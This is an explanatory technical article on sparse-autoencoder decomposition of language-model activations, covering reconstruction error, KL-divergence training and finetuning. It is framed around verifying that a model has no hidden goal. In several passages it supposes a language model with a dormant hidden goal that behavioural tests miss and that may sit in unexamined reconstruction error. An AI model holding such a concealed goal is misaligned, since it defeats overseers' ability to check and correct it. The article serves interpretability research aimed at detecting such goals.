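# Decomposing neural networks by what they compute, and whether the result can show that something is absent

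## What gets decomposed and what is left over

Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but the numbers inside it are set by an automatic optimisation on data, and nobody can tell what the network will do or why just by reading them. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work this out. They usually start with decomposition, which means splitting part of the network into pieces simple enough for a person to examine one by one, such as a pattern that appears whenever the text is in French.

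One reason to decompose a model is to look for things that never show up in its answers. Suppose a developer worries that a language model has a hidden goal. Behavioural tests may reveal the goal, but if they don't, the model may still have it, because the tests may not have included a situation that triggers it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that require examining the internals, because behavioural tests "can only confirm presence". But it also warns that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. A search of the internals can show that something is absent only to the extent that it covers them, so the value of a decomposition for this purpose depends heavily on what it leaves out.

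### Activations and weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a list of numbers, which every layer updates. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, an activation has 768 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer takes the activation h and does two things:

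h′ = h + attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. In its plain form, it multiplies the activation by one matrix, sets the negative results to zero (a step called ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

The weights are the constants in those matrices. They are fixed once training ends, whereas the activations change with each text. This difference matters to someone who hopes to rule something out, because activations show what happened on the texts that were run, while the weights determine what the network would do on any text. But a weight matrix is hard to read, and most work on decomposition has started from activations.

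### Why single neurons are poor units

The obvious pieces of an activation are its individual numbers, or neurons. A neuron is easy to interpret if it tracks only one thing, such as French or legal language. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that some neurons do this, but that they seem to be rare in large language models. A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

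The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is French".) *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives an example in which two yes-or-no features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is positive, the first feature is present, and if h is negative, the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h is then zero and the readout reports neither. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in one out of ten thousand. Features that are rare enough can therefore share a dimension with very few errors.

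In this example, h keeps the information about the features almost intact, but a linear readout, which can only multiply h by one constant and add another, explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. So, as Shi and colleagues point out, a low score from a linear probe (a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations) need not mean that the feature is absent.

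A second example from the same survey puts three features into two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the readouts for the other two are negative, ReLU sets them to zero, and recovery is exact. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when no feature is active, so no readout of any kind can distinguish the two cases.

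Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features lie on two separate neurons, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only two features in two dimensions and their directions are still at right angles. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose although there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Whether or not superposition is the cause, the neuron is the wrong unit. Directions in activation space are probably a better one, and there may well be more feature directions than dimensions.

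### The standard sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its other name is a dictionary, after the long list of directions that it learns. Each entry in the list is a latent. For a given activation, an encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions to produce a copy of the activation, ĥ. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the baseline form, which in simplified symbols is:

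z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are offsets, and each column of D is the direction of one latent. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to λ times the total firing strength of the latents. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets until the loss is low on average over a very large number of activations.

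Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of latents in use at a token position, whose average is called L0. But that count jumps when a latent switches on and is flat everywhere else, so it provides no useful gradient for training. In practice, the penalty depends on the latents' strengths instead. Barez and colleagues explain that this is why researchers usually hold each latent's direction to length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by making all the strengths smaller and all the directions longer, without making the dictionary any sparser.

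Suppose the activation is h = (2, 0.3) and the dictionary has three latents with the directions from the example above, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, b is zero, c is −0.2 for every latent, and λ is 0.4. The encoder's scores are then 1.8, −0.94 and −1.46. ReLU zeroes the two negative scores, so only the first latent fires, with strength 1.8, and the copy is (1.8, 0). The leftover is h minus the copy, which is (0.2, 0.3). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, and the loss is their sum, 0.85.

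Setting the latent along (1, 0) to 2.17 and the one along (−0.5, 0.87) to 0.35 would give a near-perfect copy, but the strengths would then sum to 2.52 and the loss would rise to about 1.01. With these directions and this λ, no combination of strengths brings the loss below 0.85. The 0.2 in the leftover is shrinkage, which occurs because the penalty pulls the active latent below the strength that would fit best. The 0.3 is content that the dictionary drops because including it would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error.

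Two later designs reduce shrinkage but still leave some reconstruction error. A TopK dictionary keeps the k strongest latents and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty on strength. A JumpReLU dictionary learns a separate threshold for each latent.

### Reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the difference h − ĥ. Analysts who study a dictionary study its latents, so the error goes uninspected. This often does no harm when they are looking for something specific, such as a latent for French, and find it. But studying the latents cannot establish that a network has no hidden goal, because the trace of that goal could lie entirely in the error.

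This is more likely for rare concepts. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet found that a dictionary is more likely to have learned a concept that occurs often. A goal that is active only in unusual circumstances would therefore be among the last things to get a latent.

The usual measure of the error, the share of the activations' variance that the copy fails to explain, can be badly misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and these explained 99.96 percent of the variance. But about 99.9 percent of that model's variance lies along one direction, because early layers write a few enormous values that attract attention to certain tokens. The dictionaries copied that direction almost perfectly but missed 33 percent of the variance outside it. Because that remainder is only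 about 0.1 percent of the total variance, missing a third of it adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the measured error. Across the models in that comparison, dictionaries with 64 active latents left between 12 and 33 percent of the variance outside the top direction unexplained.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error itself, which bears on whether a bigger dictionary would remove it, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025). They used published dictionaries for three open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 stretches of text, each 1,024 tokens long, through the models and discarded the first 200 positions of each, which are easier for the dictionaries to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of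 these to predict the error from the original activation, and tested the predictions on the rest.

The linear regressions predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and 70 to 95 percent of the variance of its squared length. They should have failed if the error were noise. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as "about half", but the range is safer to quote. Shi and colleagues recommend caution with "about half" because the underlying score is an average over coordinates, which need not equal the share of the total error.

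The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries get wider. Engels and colleagues think it consists largely of features that the dictionary has not learned yet. If so, adding latents would eventually capture much of it. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0 while the number of latents grew by orders of magnitude, though it fell somewhat in other layers. Using a search procedure to choose the latents afresh for each activation cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the unpredictable part. Dictionaries of every size also reconstructed the same contexts poorly, so the errors of a small dictionary predicted well where a large one would fail.

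Shi and colleagues report a fitted curve for unexplained variance at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, given by 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317). By that formula, a dictionary with 16,000 latents leaves about 31 percent unexplained, one with a million leaves about 22 percent, and one of unlimited size would still leave 18.6 percent. The last figure is an extrapolation well beyond any trained dictionary, and nobody has proved that such a floor exists. However, Gao and colleagues found that their own scaling curves fitted much better with a constant term of this kind.

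It is less clear what the stubborn part is. It might be structure in the model that a sparse list of directions cannot express, or error that the dictionary adds because the encoder gets the strengths of the latents slightly wrong in a way that depends nonlinearly on the input. Engels and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. To test it, they built artificial activations from known latents and added noise to either the activation or the copy. Their split into predictable and unpredictable error distinguished the two kinds of noise quite well. The same test did not work on artificial activations made from random directions, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The answer matters a lot for the hidden-goal question, because a mechanism of the model could be hidden in structure that a dictionary cannot express, but not in error that the dictionary introduced.

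The experiments do show that both parts of the error affect the model's performance. Engels and colleagues put the dictionary's copy back into the running model, then restored one part of the error or the other. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size.

### What the error does to the output

That last experiment measures how much the model's predictions change when the copy replaces the activation, rather than how far the copy is from the activation. The standard measure of this change is the KL divergence. At each position, a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. If P is a token's probability in the original model and Q is its probability after the replacement, the KL divergence at that position is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all possible next tokens.

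Suppose there are only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after the replacement it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the replacement had given 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.04. If it had left the probabilities unchanged, the divergence would be zero. The divergence depends on the whole distribution, whereas the ordinary training loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next.

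Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether dictionary errors change a model's output more than random errors of the same size. He ran two million tokens through GPT-2 small and replaced each residual stream activation with either the dictionary's copy or a random point at the same distance from the original. Both replacements have the same reconstruction error, which dictionary training penalizes, but the dictionary's copies produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence in the output, depending on the layer. The copies are shorter than the original activations, but this does not explain the difference, because rescaling the originals to the same length barely changed the output. For dictionaries trained on the outputs of attention blocks, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

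The result puzzled people at the time, and Gurnee himself proposed the explanation that has held up best. Suppose that activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, and that the other 500 have little effect on later layers. Much of a random error then lies in dimensions that matter little. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with a more realistic random error, the difference between two artificial activations whose dimensions varied together as those of real activations do. The dictionary errors still differed from purely random errors, but they generally looked ordinary next to the more realistic ones. The two were nearly the same at layer 6, although other layers varied considerably.

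So "pathological" was too strong a word, but the follow-up gives little reason to disregard the error. If a dictionary's error disturbs the output about as much as a shift along directions in which real activations vary, then the error lies in the part of the space that the model uses. Both studies also show that two errors of the same length can differ several-fold in their effect on the output, a difference that squared-error loss does not measure.

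Conversely, a small part of an activation can have most of the effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment from a 2026 report by Gurnee and others, who chose directions by their effect on the model's later outputs. The component along those directions accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of the vectors that represented concepts. Swapping that component for the same component of a second concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5 percent. The models were proprietary and there is no known replication, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Still, if a few percent of the variance can change an answer, a decomposition that leaves only a few percent unexplained could be missing something that affects the output.

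At larger scale, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It scored 98.2 percent on a common scale where 0 is the model's performance with the activation replaced by zeros and 100 is its original performance. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that nearly any replacement scores well on this scale. Gao and colleagues proposed a more natural measure, the amount of compute needed to train a model as good as the one with the dictionary inserted. By that measure, GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted was as good as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

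### Four meanings of "complete"

When somebody says that a decomposition is complete, or nearly so, they may have any of four things in mind:

1. The copy matches the activation, so that h − ĥ is close to zero.
2. The model's output stays the same when the decomposition replaces the original part.
3. The parts add up to the network's weights, with nothing left over.
4. Every mechanism in the network appears among the parts, and someone has identified it.

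A reconstruction with zero error would preserve the model's output, but no sparse dictionary achieves this, and Gurnee's experiment shows that the size of a nonzero error is a poor guide to its effect on the output. An unchanged output is also weak evidence about mechanisms. Circuit tracing, which graphs how latents influence one another on a given prompt, can match the model's output exactly because it includes the reconstruction error as extra nodes. In one 18-layer model that Shi and colleagues discuss, 39 percent of the weighted influence from input to output ran through those nodes, which nobody had interpreted. They grade claims about features on a six-level scale and distinguish substituting a reconstruction that preserves the output from what they call mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that an account can be used to predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

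A decomposition can account for all of the weights without explaining anything. For example, if a random matrix is subtracted from a weight matrix, the random matrix and the remainder add up exactly to the original. The pieces also need to be simple, and the network should need only a few of them at a time.

Existing methods target different items on the list. Standard, gated and Matryoshka dictionaries are trained to match the activation. End-to-end training fits a dictionary to keep the model's final predictions unchanged. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts that are meant to add up to the original weights. Its more recent forms also train against worst-case ablations, which remove whichever supposedly idle parts would do the most damage. This is the closest anyone has come to targeting the mechanisms. An unqualified claim that a model contains no hidden goal would require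 either a full inventory of mechanisms or a separate argument that the search would have found the goal if it existed.

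## Training a dictionary to preserve the model's output

If the size of a dictionary's error is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output, one remedy is to train the dictionary to preserve that output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for sparse autoencoders and called it end-to-end training. Tamkin and colleagues had trained a similar kind of codebook through a whole network in 2023, but they had to retrain the language model along with it to get adequate performance, whereas Braun and colleagues left the model unchanged.

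They argue against squared error because only a few latents can fire at once, and squared error favors using them to reproduce the largest components of the activations, whether or not later layers use those components. A bigger dictionary can also lower the error by splitting one latent into several narrow ones. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the ordinary dictionary had separate latents for the "by" in "Directed by", "killed by" and "stop by", while an end-to-end dictionary had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in many different contexts. In the limit, a dictionary could give every training example its own latent, which would reproduce the activations perfectly but explain nothing.

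### How the training works

Ordinary training needs only a store of saved activations. End-to-end training needs the model itself, because every step runs it:

1. Run the original model on a stretch of text. Save the activation h at the chosen layer and the probabilities P that the model gives to the possible next tokens.
2. Pass h through the dictionary to get the copy ĥ.
3. Put ĥ in place of h and run the remaining layers, which produce new probabilities Q.
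4. Compute the KL divergence between P and Q, average it over token positions, and add the sparsity penalty.
5. Work backwards through the remaining layers to find how a small change to each number in ĥ would change the loss (this is backpropagation), and continue back into the dictionary. Update the dictionary's weights only.

The gradient passes through the later layers, so it depends on how they use the activation. Their weights stay frozen because otherwise the model might adapt to the dictionary, and the dictionary would then describe a different model from the one under study.

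Braun and colleagues compared three losses. Write S for the sparsity penalty, which is (λ/d)(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), where d is the length of the activation. Write h⁽¹⁾ to h⁽ⁿ⁾ for the original activations at the n later layers, and ĥ⁽¹⁾ to ĥ⁽ⁿ⁾ for the activations there when the copy is in place. The losses are:

local: ‖h − ĥ‖² + S

KL only: KL + S

KL plus later layers: KL + S + β/(n + 1) × (‖h⁽¹⁾ − ĥ⁽¹⁾‖² + … + ‖h⁽ⁿ⁾ − ĥ⁽ⁿ⁾‖²)

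The last of these has no term for the error at the dictionary's own layer. The constant β sets how much the later activations count.

Published formulas differ in whether P or Q comes first in the divergence. The two orders give different values, so it's worth checking the code before comparing numbers across papers.

### Two errors that squared error ranks the wrong way round

Suppose the activation is (5, 0.55). The later layers ignore the first number and multiply the second by 4 to get the log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". The log-odds are then 2.2, which is a probability of 0.9 for "yes". Two dictionaries, A and B, copy this activation differently:

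| Dictionary | Copy | Squared error | Probability of "yes" | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| B | (3.5, 0.5) | 2.25 | 0.88 | 0.002 |

By squared error, A is 11 times better than B. By KL divergence, B is about 120 times better than A.

The two losses also have different gradients. The gradient of squared error is largest for the first number in B's copy, even though that number has no effect on the answer. The gradient of the KL divergence along that number is always zero, so the KL term does nothing to preserve a latent that writes only in that direction. The sparsity penalty keeps reducing the latent's strength until it stops firing. For small errors, KL divergence is approximately a squared error with a separate weight for each direction. In this example the weights are 0 for the first number and about 0.72 for the second, while ordinary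 squared error gives both a weight of 1.

Something very similar happens in GPT-2 small. Before layer 10, the direction with the most variance is almost exactly the direction in which the first token's activation is enormous, much as Delisle and Tan found in Qwen. Braun and colleagues found a cluster of latents that all pointed partly away from this direction. The local dictionary had 593 latents in the cluster, and the one trained on KL plus later layers had 2. The second dictionary reconstructed the component along this direction well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996 with the original) but poorly at all other tokens (0.262).

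To test whether the bad copying lost anything, they took the original model and replaced that component, at every position but the first, with its value from unrelated text. This changed the output by only 0.01 nats, less than the same replacement did for any other direction in the top 30. So the local dictionary had devoted hundreds of latents to a number that the model hardly uses outside the first position, at least on ordinary web text.

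### The first experiments

The main tests used the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layers 2, 6 and 10 (counting from zero, out of 12). Each dictionary had 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 stretches of web text of 1,024 tokens each. Braun and colleagues measured performance by cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-2 small scores 3.139 on their test text. They then picked dictionaries that raised this figure by similar amounts and counted how many latents each needed. The table gives L0, with the rise in cross-entropy in brackets:

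| Layer | Local | KL only | KL plus later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.145) | 27.5 (0.144) | 36.8 (0.125) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

Local dictionaries needed about 1.9 to 2.6 times as many active latents as end-to-end ones for the same increase in loss. At layer 6, with the same number of active latents (L0), both kinds of end-to-end dictionary increased the loss by less than 45 percent of the increase from a local one. Giving the local dictionaries more latents or twice the training text made no noticeable difference, so extra compute alone doesn't explain the gap. End-to-end dictionaries also did better on TinyStories-1M, a far smaller model.

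Latents from dictionaries trained on KL plus later layers were not obviously harder to interpret than those from locally trained dictionaries. In an automated test, one language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, and a second used the description to predict where the latent would fire. The dictionaries trained on KL plus later layers scored about as well as local ones with a similar L0. Training at layer 2 on one A100 graphics processor took 12 hours 24 minutes with the KL loss, compared with 3 hours 45 minutes with the local loss.

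Dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output unsurprisingly do better at preserving it. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves, as a case of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target). They reply that a good explanation should explain more of a network's performance anyway. That seems right, but a dictionary can also reproduce the model's output through a different computation from the one the model uses.

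### Why KL alone lets later activations leave their usual path

Many different activations at the later layers lead to the same list of output probabilities at a given position. The KL loss is equal for all of them, so training on it does not favor the activations the model normally computes.

The sparsity penalty can even favour producing the output in a different way from the model. Suppose the activation in the example has a third number, which is always zero in real activations but which the later layers would multiply by 10 if it weren't. The dictionary can now reach log-odds of 2.2 by writing 0.55 along the second direction, as the model does, or 0.22 along the third. The KL divergence is zero either way. But the directions all have length one, so the penalty is 0.55 for writing along the second and only 0.22 for the third. Training will therefore favour the third, and the dictionary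 will match the model's output exactly while having a latent for something the model never represents.

The measurements at layer 6 are consistent with this. When the two dictionaries raised cross-entropy by about the same amount, the KL-only dictionary had a much larger squared error than the local one at every later layer. Braun and colleagues also found that KL-only dictionaries trained from two random seeds learned quite different latents, whereas two local dictionaries learned similar ones. Many sets of latents seem to produce the right output in different ways. This is a serious defect for anyone looking for a hidden goal, because a latent that appears with one seed may be missing with another, in which case its absence from a single dictionary mostly reflects the training run rather than the model.

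Part of the departure is a difference in scale. Transformers rescale the activation before each block uses it, so a copy that is too short can still give the block nearly the right input. Excluding the first position, the KL-only copies averaged 67, 31 and 15 percent of the original length at layers 2, 6 and 10, while the local copies averaged 98, 92 and 91 percent. Later blocks still add their outputs to the residual stream, so a copy that is too short makes up too little of the sum. Rescaling the activations before comparing them removed much of the error, but the KL-only dictionary was still the worst of the three.

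Adding the squared error at later layers to the training loss fixes most of this. The later activations were about as close to the originals as with a local dictionary, and the latents were similar across seeds. The reconstructions were still only 74, 56 and 32 percent of the original length.

The extra loss also has drawbacks. At layer 6, the dictionary trained with it used 36.8 latents, compared with 27.5 for the KL-only dictionary, though it increased the model's loss slightly less. The extra loss adds another constant to tune, β, which was 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10. It also brings back some of the pressure to reconstruct components that don't affect the output, which end-to-end training was meant to remove. A component that the dictionary drops is still missing from the residual stream several layers later unless something overwrites it, and the extra loss penalizes that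 even if nothing reads the component. It added only a few minutes of training time.

### Measuring the damage to the output

Around the same time, Gao and colleagues trained with squared error and used the model's output only for evaluation. When they fixed the number of active latents and varied only dictionary size, squared error and KL divergence were related by a clean power law. That relationship could break down when they changed the number of active latents at test time without retraining. TopK dictionaries also improved on earlier designs more in the output measures than in squared error. Squared error is therefore a fair proxy for how well a dictionary preserves the output when comparing dictionaries of one design at one sparsity, but a much weaker one across designs.

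To get a figure like the 10 percent of compute for GPT-4, one measures the loss with the dictionary inserted, finds how much compute it takes to train a model of the same family to that loss, and divides by the compute used to train the original model. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, even a small rise in loss gives a low percentage. If loss were proportional to compute to the power of -0.05, a 12 percent rise in loss would correspond to losing 90 percent of the compute. The dictionary dates from 2024 and was trained on squared error alone, so the figure is a baseline for ordinary training, not a limit on what end-to-end training could achieve. Few people outside the large labs can repeat the measurement, because it requires a family of models trained in the same way.

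Cross-entropy can mislead as a measure of output faithfulness, because it can improve even when the replacement describes the original model badly. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the probability of the correct one is 0.6 in the original model and 0.9 after the replacement. The cross-entropy improves from 0.51 to 0.11, but the KL divergence is 0.31 nats, which is worse than dictionary A's result above.

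In practice, a dictionary can lower a model's cross-entropy while changing its output more than an ordinary dictionary does. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that, for each token, takes its activation from whichever layer matters most to the prediction. With 64 active latents, inserting the dictionary's copy of the activation made cross-entropy 0.20 lower than in the untouched model, whereas an ordinary TopK dictionary made it 0.10 higher. But the new dictionary's KL divergence was 495, compared with 109 for the TopK one. (These must be totals over many tokens, so only their relative size is meaningful.) After they finetuned the decoder with a KL term, the divergence fell to 98 and cross-entropy rose to 0.07 above the untouched model's.

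They regard the drop in cross-entropy as an advantage, because the copy leaves out parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. That may be useful for some purposes, but for someone who wants to know what the model does, a copy that predicts better than the model is as much a failure as one that predicts worse. Readers would not see this problem in a table of cross-entropy scores.

### A short finetune at the end

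The slowdown that Braun and colleagues measured understates the extra compute that end-to-end training needs on larger models. In ordinary training, one can run the model only up to the chosen layer, save the activations and train several dictionaries on them. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, works through an example with six dictionaries at the middle layer. End-to-end training runs the model twice forwards and once backwards, which takes four times as much compute as one forward run. Running the model to the output instead of stopping halfway doubles that, and no longer sharing activations among the six dictionaries multiplies it by six. Collecting activations therefore takes up to 48 times as much compute as in ordinary training. End-to-end training also rules out shuffling activations from different texts, although shuffling usually helps training.

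Karvonen's alternative is to train on squared error almost to the end and then switch, for the last 25 million tokens, to

loss = ½ × (‖h − ĥ‖² + α × KL), with α = ‖h − ĥ‖² / KL

plus whatever sparsity penalty the dictionary already had. The training code recalculates α for each batch and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, α is 500 and both terms equal 200. Their average is 200 as well, the same as the squared error alone, so the sparsity penalty keeps its old weight relative to the rest. Karvonen saw the ratio vary from 50 to 1,000 between settings, which would make a fixed constant a nuisance to tune. The rule has a side effect that is easy to miss. The combined figure always equals the squared error, whatever the KL divergence is doing, so the KL divergence needs a curve of its own.

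Finetuning cut the rise in cross-entropy by 20 to 50 percent on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. For dictionaries with 65,000 latents on Gemma, when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active, finetuning matched or beat training on both losses throughout and took about half the time. With only 20 active, it did worse and hadn't finished converging. Finetuning on KL alone gave virtually the same loss on held-out text as finetuning on both, but a much larger squared error.

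The squared error in this formula is at the dictionary's own layer, whereas Braun and colleagues compute theirs at the later layers. "KL plus squared error" can mean either, so good results for one may not hold for the other.

More surprisingly, a rank-two correction to the dictionary's weights, nearly the smallest possible, captured more than half of the benefit of finetuning. Small extra layers placed after the dictionary captured about 60 percent, and adding them on top of the finetune gained almost nothing. All of these methods seem to repair the same simple error. This complicates the original argument for end-to-end training, because a rank-two correction can't relearn 65,000 latents. Much of the output damage from a local dictionary may come from a systematic flaw in how it combines its latents rather than from learning the wrong ones.

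But training on the output from the start probably does produce different latents. Karvonen scored the dictionaries on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful latents are. One test checks whether changing a few latents can make the model place a city in a different country without changing its answer about the language spoken there. Dictionaries trained on both losses throughout did notably worse than local ones on several tests, although their cross-entropy was comparable. Karvonen suspects that the lack of shuffling caused this. He also allows that these latents may be more faithful to the model but harder to interpret, which the tests can't determine.

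After the short finetune, ReLU dictionaries scored better at isolating single concepts but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. TopK dictionaries showed smaller, less consistent changes. ReLU dictionaries are subject to shrinkage, so they may have had more room to improve.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and finetuned a few of them in this way. Their version adds a constant that weights the KL term relative to the squared error, and it is the same as Karvonen's when the constant is 1. They don't report separate results for the finetuned dictionaries, so the release shows that the method is practical at that scale but not how much it helps.

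Researchers have also applied output losses to transcoders, sparse dictionaries that replace a layer's computation by predicting its output from its input. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) found that finetuning on KL divergence could improve the model's performance with a transcoder patched in. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained its transcoders with an extra "bridging" loss that helps their outputs fit in with later computation. Without this loss, the error in the activations stayed very low but the KL divergence rose, most of all when transcoders replaced the last few layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also tests transcoders trained on KL, using inputs prepared differently from those in training.

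Training also requires choosing which output to preserve. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trained two KL-only dictionaries as baselines. One matched the model's predictions at the positions where the copy was inserted, and the other matched its predictions at the tokens that followed. The results can differ because an activation may hold information that doesn't affect the next word but matters a sentence later.

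### Equal error, different information

An analyst may care more about what a probe could read from the activation than about the model's next word. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two dictionaries can have the same squared error and the same L0 but preserve different linear probes.

The proof needs only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One dictionary copies them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Each uses one latent per activation and has a total squared error of 0.25. A linear probe is then trained to output 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. With a penalty of 0.5, a probe fitted to the original activations outputs 0.5 for the first one. A probe fitted to the second dictionary's copies also outputs 0.5 for the copy of the first activation, but one fitted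 to the first dictionary's copies outputs 0.69. For a probe that should pick out the second activation, the first dictionary's copies give 0.5 and the second's give 0.69.

Neither dictionary has lost information here, because a probe without the penalty could recover both targets exactly. But a dictionary with too few latents has to drop some directions, and the squared error is again the same whichever of two equally large directions the dictionary drops.

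Deshpande then trained dictionaries to preserve probes' predictions. For each group of activations, the training code draws random targets, fits one probe to the originals and another to the copies, and penalizes the difference between their predictions. The loss also includes squared error, because the probe penalty alone has a problem similar to that of KL alone. Rotating all the copies together doesn't change the refitted probes' predictions, but the model's later layers aren't refitted and wouldn't work on rotated activations.

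In three pairs of training runs on GPT-2 small, the new loss reduced the distortion of the probes by 10.6 to 11.4 percent, while squared error stayed the same or fell very slightly. Between 67 and 69 percent of random targets were clearly better, and 9 to 10 percent were clearly worse.

Deshpande also put the copies back into the running model. On ordinary web text, their KL divergence was 1 to 2.6 percent lower than that of the ordinary dictionaries. But their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on prompts where the model has to finish a sentence by choosing between two names. The original model gets 99.7 percent of these right. The differences are small and come from one layer of one old model, but they went the same way in all three pairs. A dictionary can evidently have a better average KL divergence and still preserve a particular ability less well, and the average doesn't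 measure behaviour that never appears in the test text.

### Choosing a loss

For most purposes, the best default is local training followed by a short finetune on both KL and squared error. This gives most of the improvement in the output with only a few percent more training, and it starts from latents that are fairly stable across seeds. Training on KL plus later layers from the start is worth the extra compute when the analysis follows a computation through several layers, because it directly penalizes later activations that differ from the original model's. Karvonen's results are a reason to score the finished latents before relying on them.

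Purely local training is still useful because it takes little compute and is the better choice when the question is what an activation contains rather than what the model does with it. This matters in a search for a hidden goal. A dormant goal may well lie along a direction that has no effect on the model's output on ordinary text, and a KL loss on that text does not penalize the dictionary for dropping such a direction. The local loss does, though only in proportion to the direction's size.

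A local dictionary has probably gone wrong if its squared error is very low but inserting its reconstruction into the model does more damage than a realistic random error of the same length. Large clusters of near-duplicate latents are another bad sign, particularly if they all lie along one high-variance direction that the model barely uses. The short finetune is also a useful diagnostic. If the KL divergence drops sharply after a few million tokens, the original dictionary had an error that was easy to fix, and conclusions about what its reconstruction error contains should wait until after the fix.

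In mixed training, one loss term can improve at the expense of the other. The combined loss doesn't show this under Karvonen's rule, so the terms need to be monitored separately. Very sparse dictionaries may need a longer finetune. The L0 of ReLU dictionaries can drift during finetuning, which makes before-and-after comparisons misleading. Karvonen corrected the drift by slightly adjusting the sparsity penalty at each step. The average KL divergence can improve while performance on a particular task gets worse, so the dictionary also needs to be tested on specific tasks.

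KL-only training is hard to recommend for interpretability. It uses somewhat fewer active latents than training on KL plus later layers, but in Karvonen's finetuning test it did not preserve the output meaningfully better than the mixed loss. Its warning signs are reconstructed activations with much smaller norms than the originals, large errors at later layers despite a small KL divergence, and latents that change with the random seed. The KL divergence does not measure any of these problems, so a low value is not a sufficient check on its own.

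## Gated and Matryoshka dictionaries

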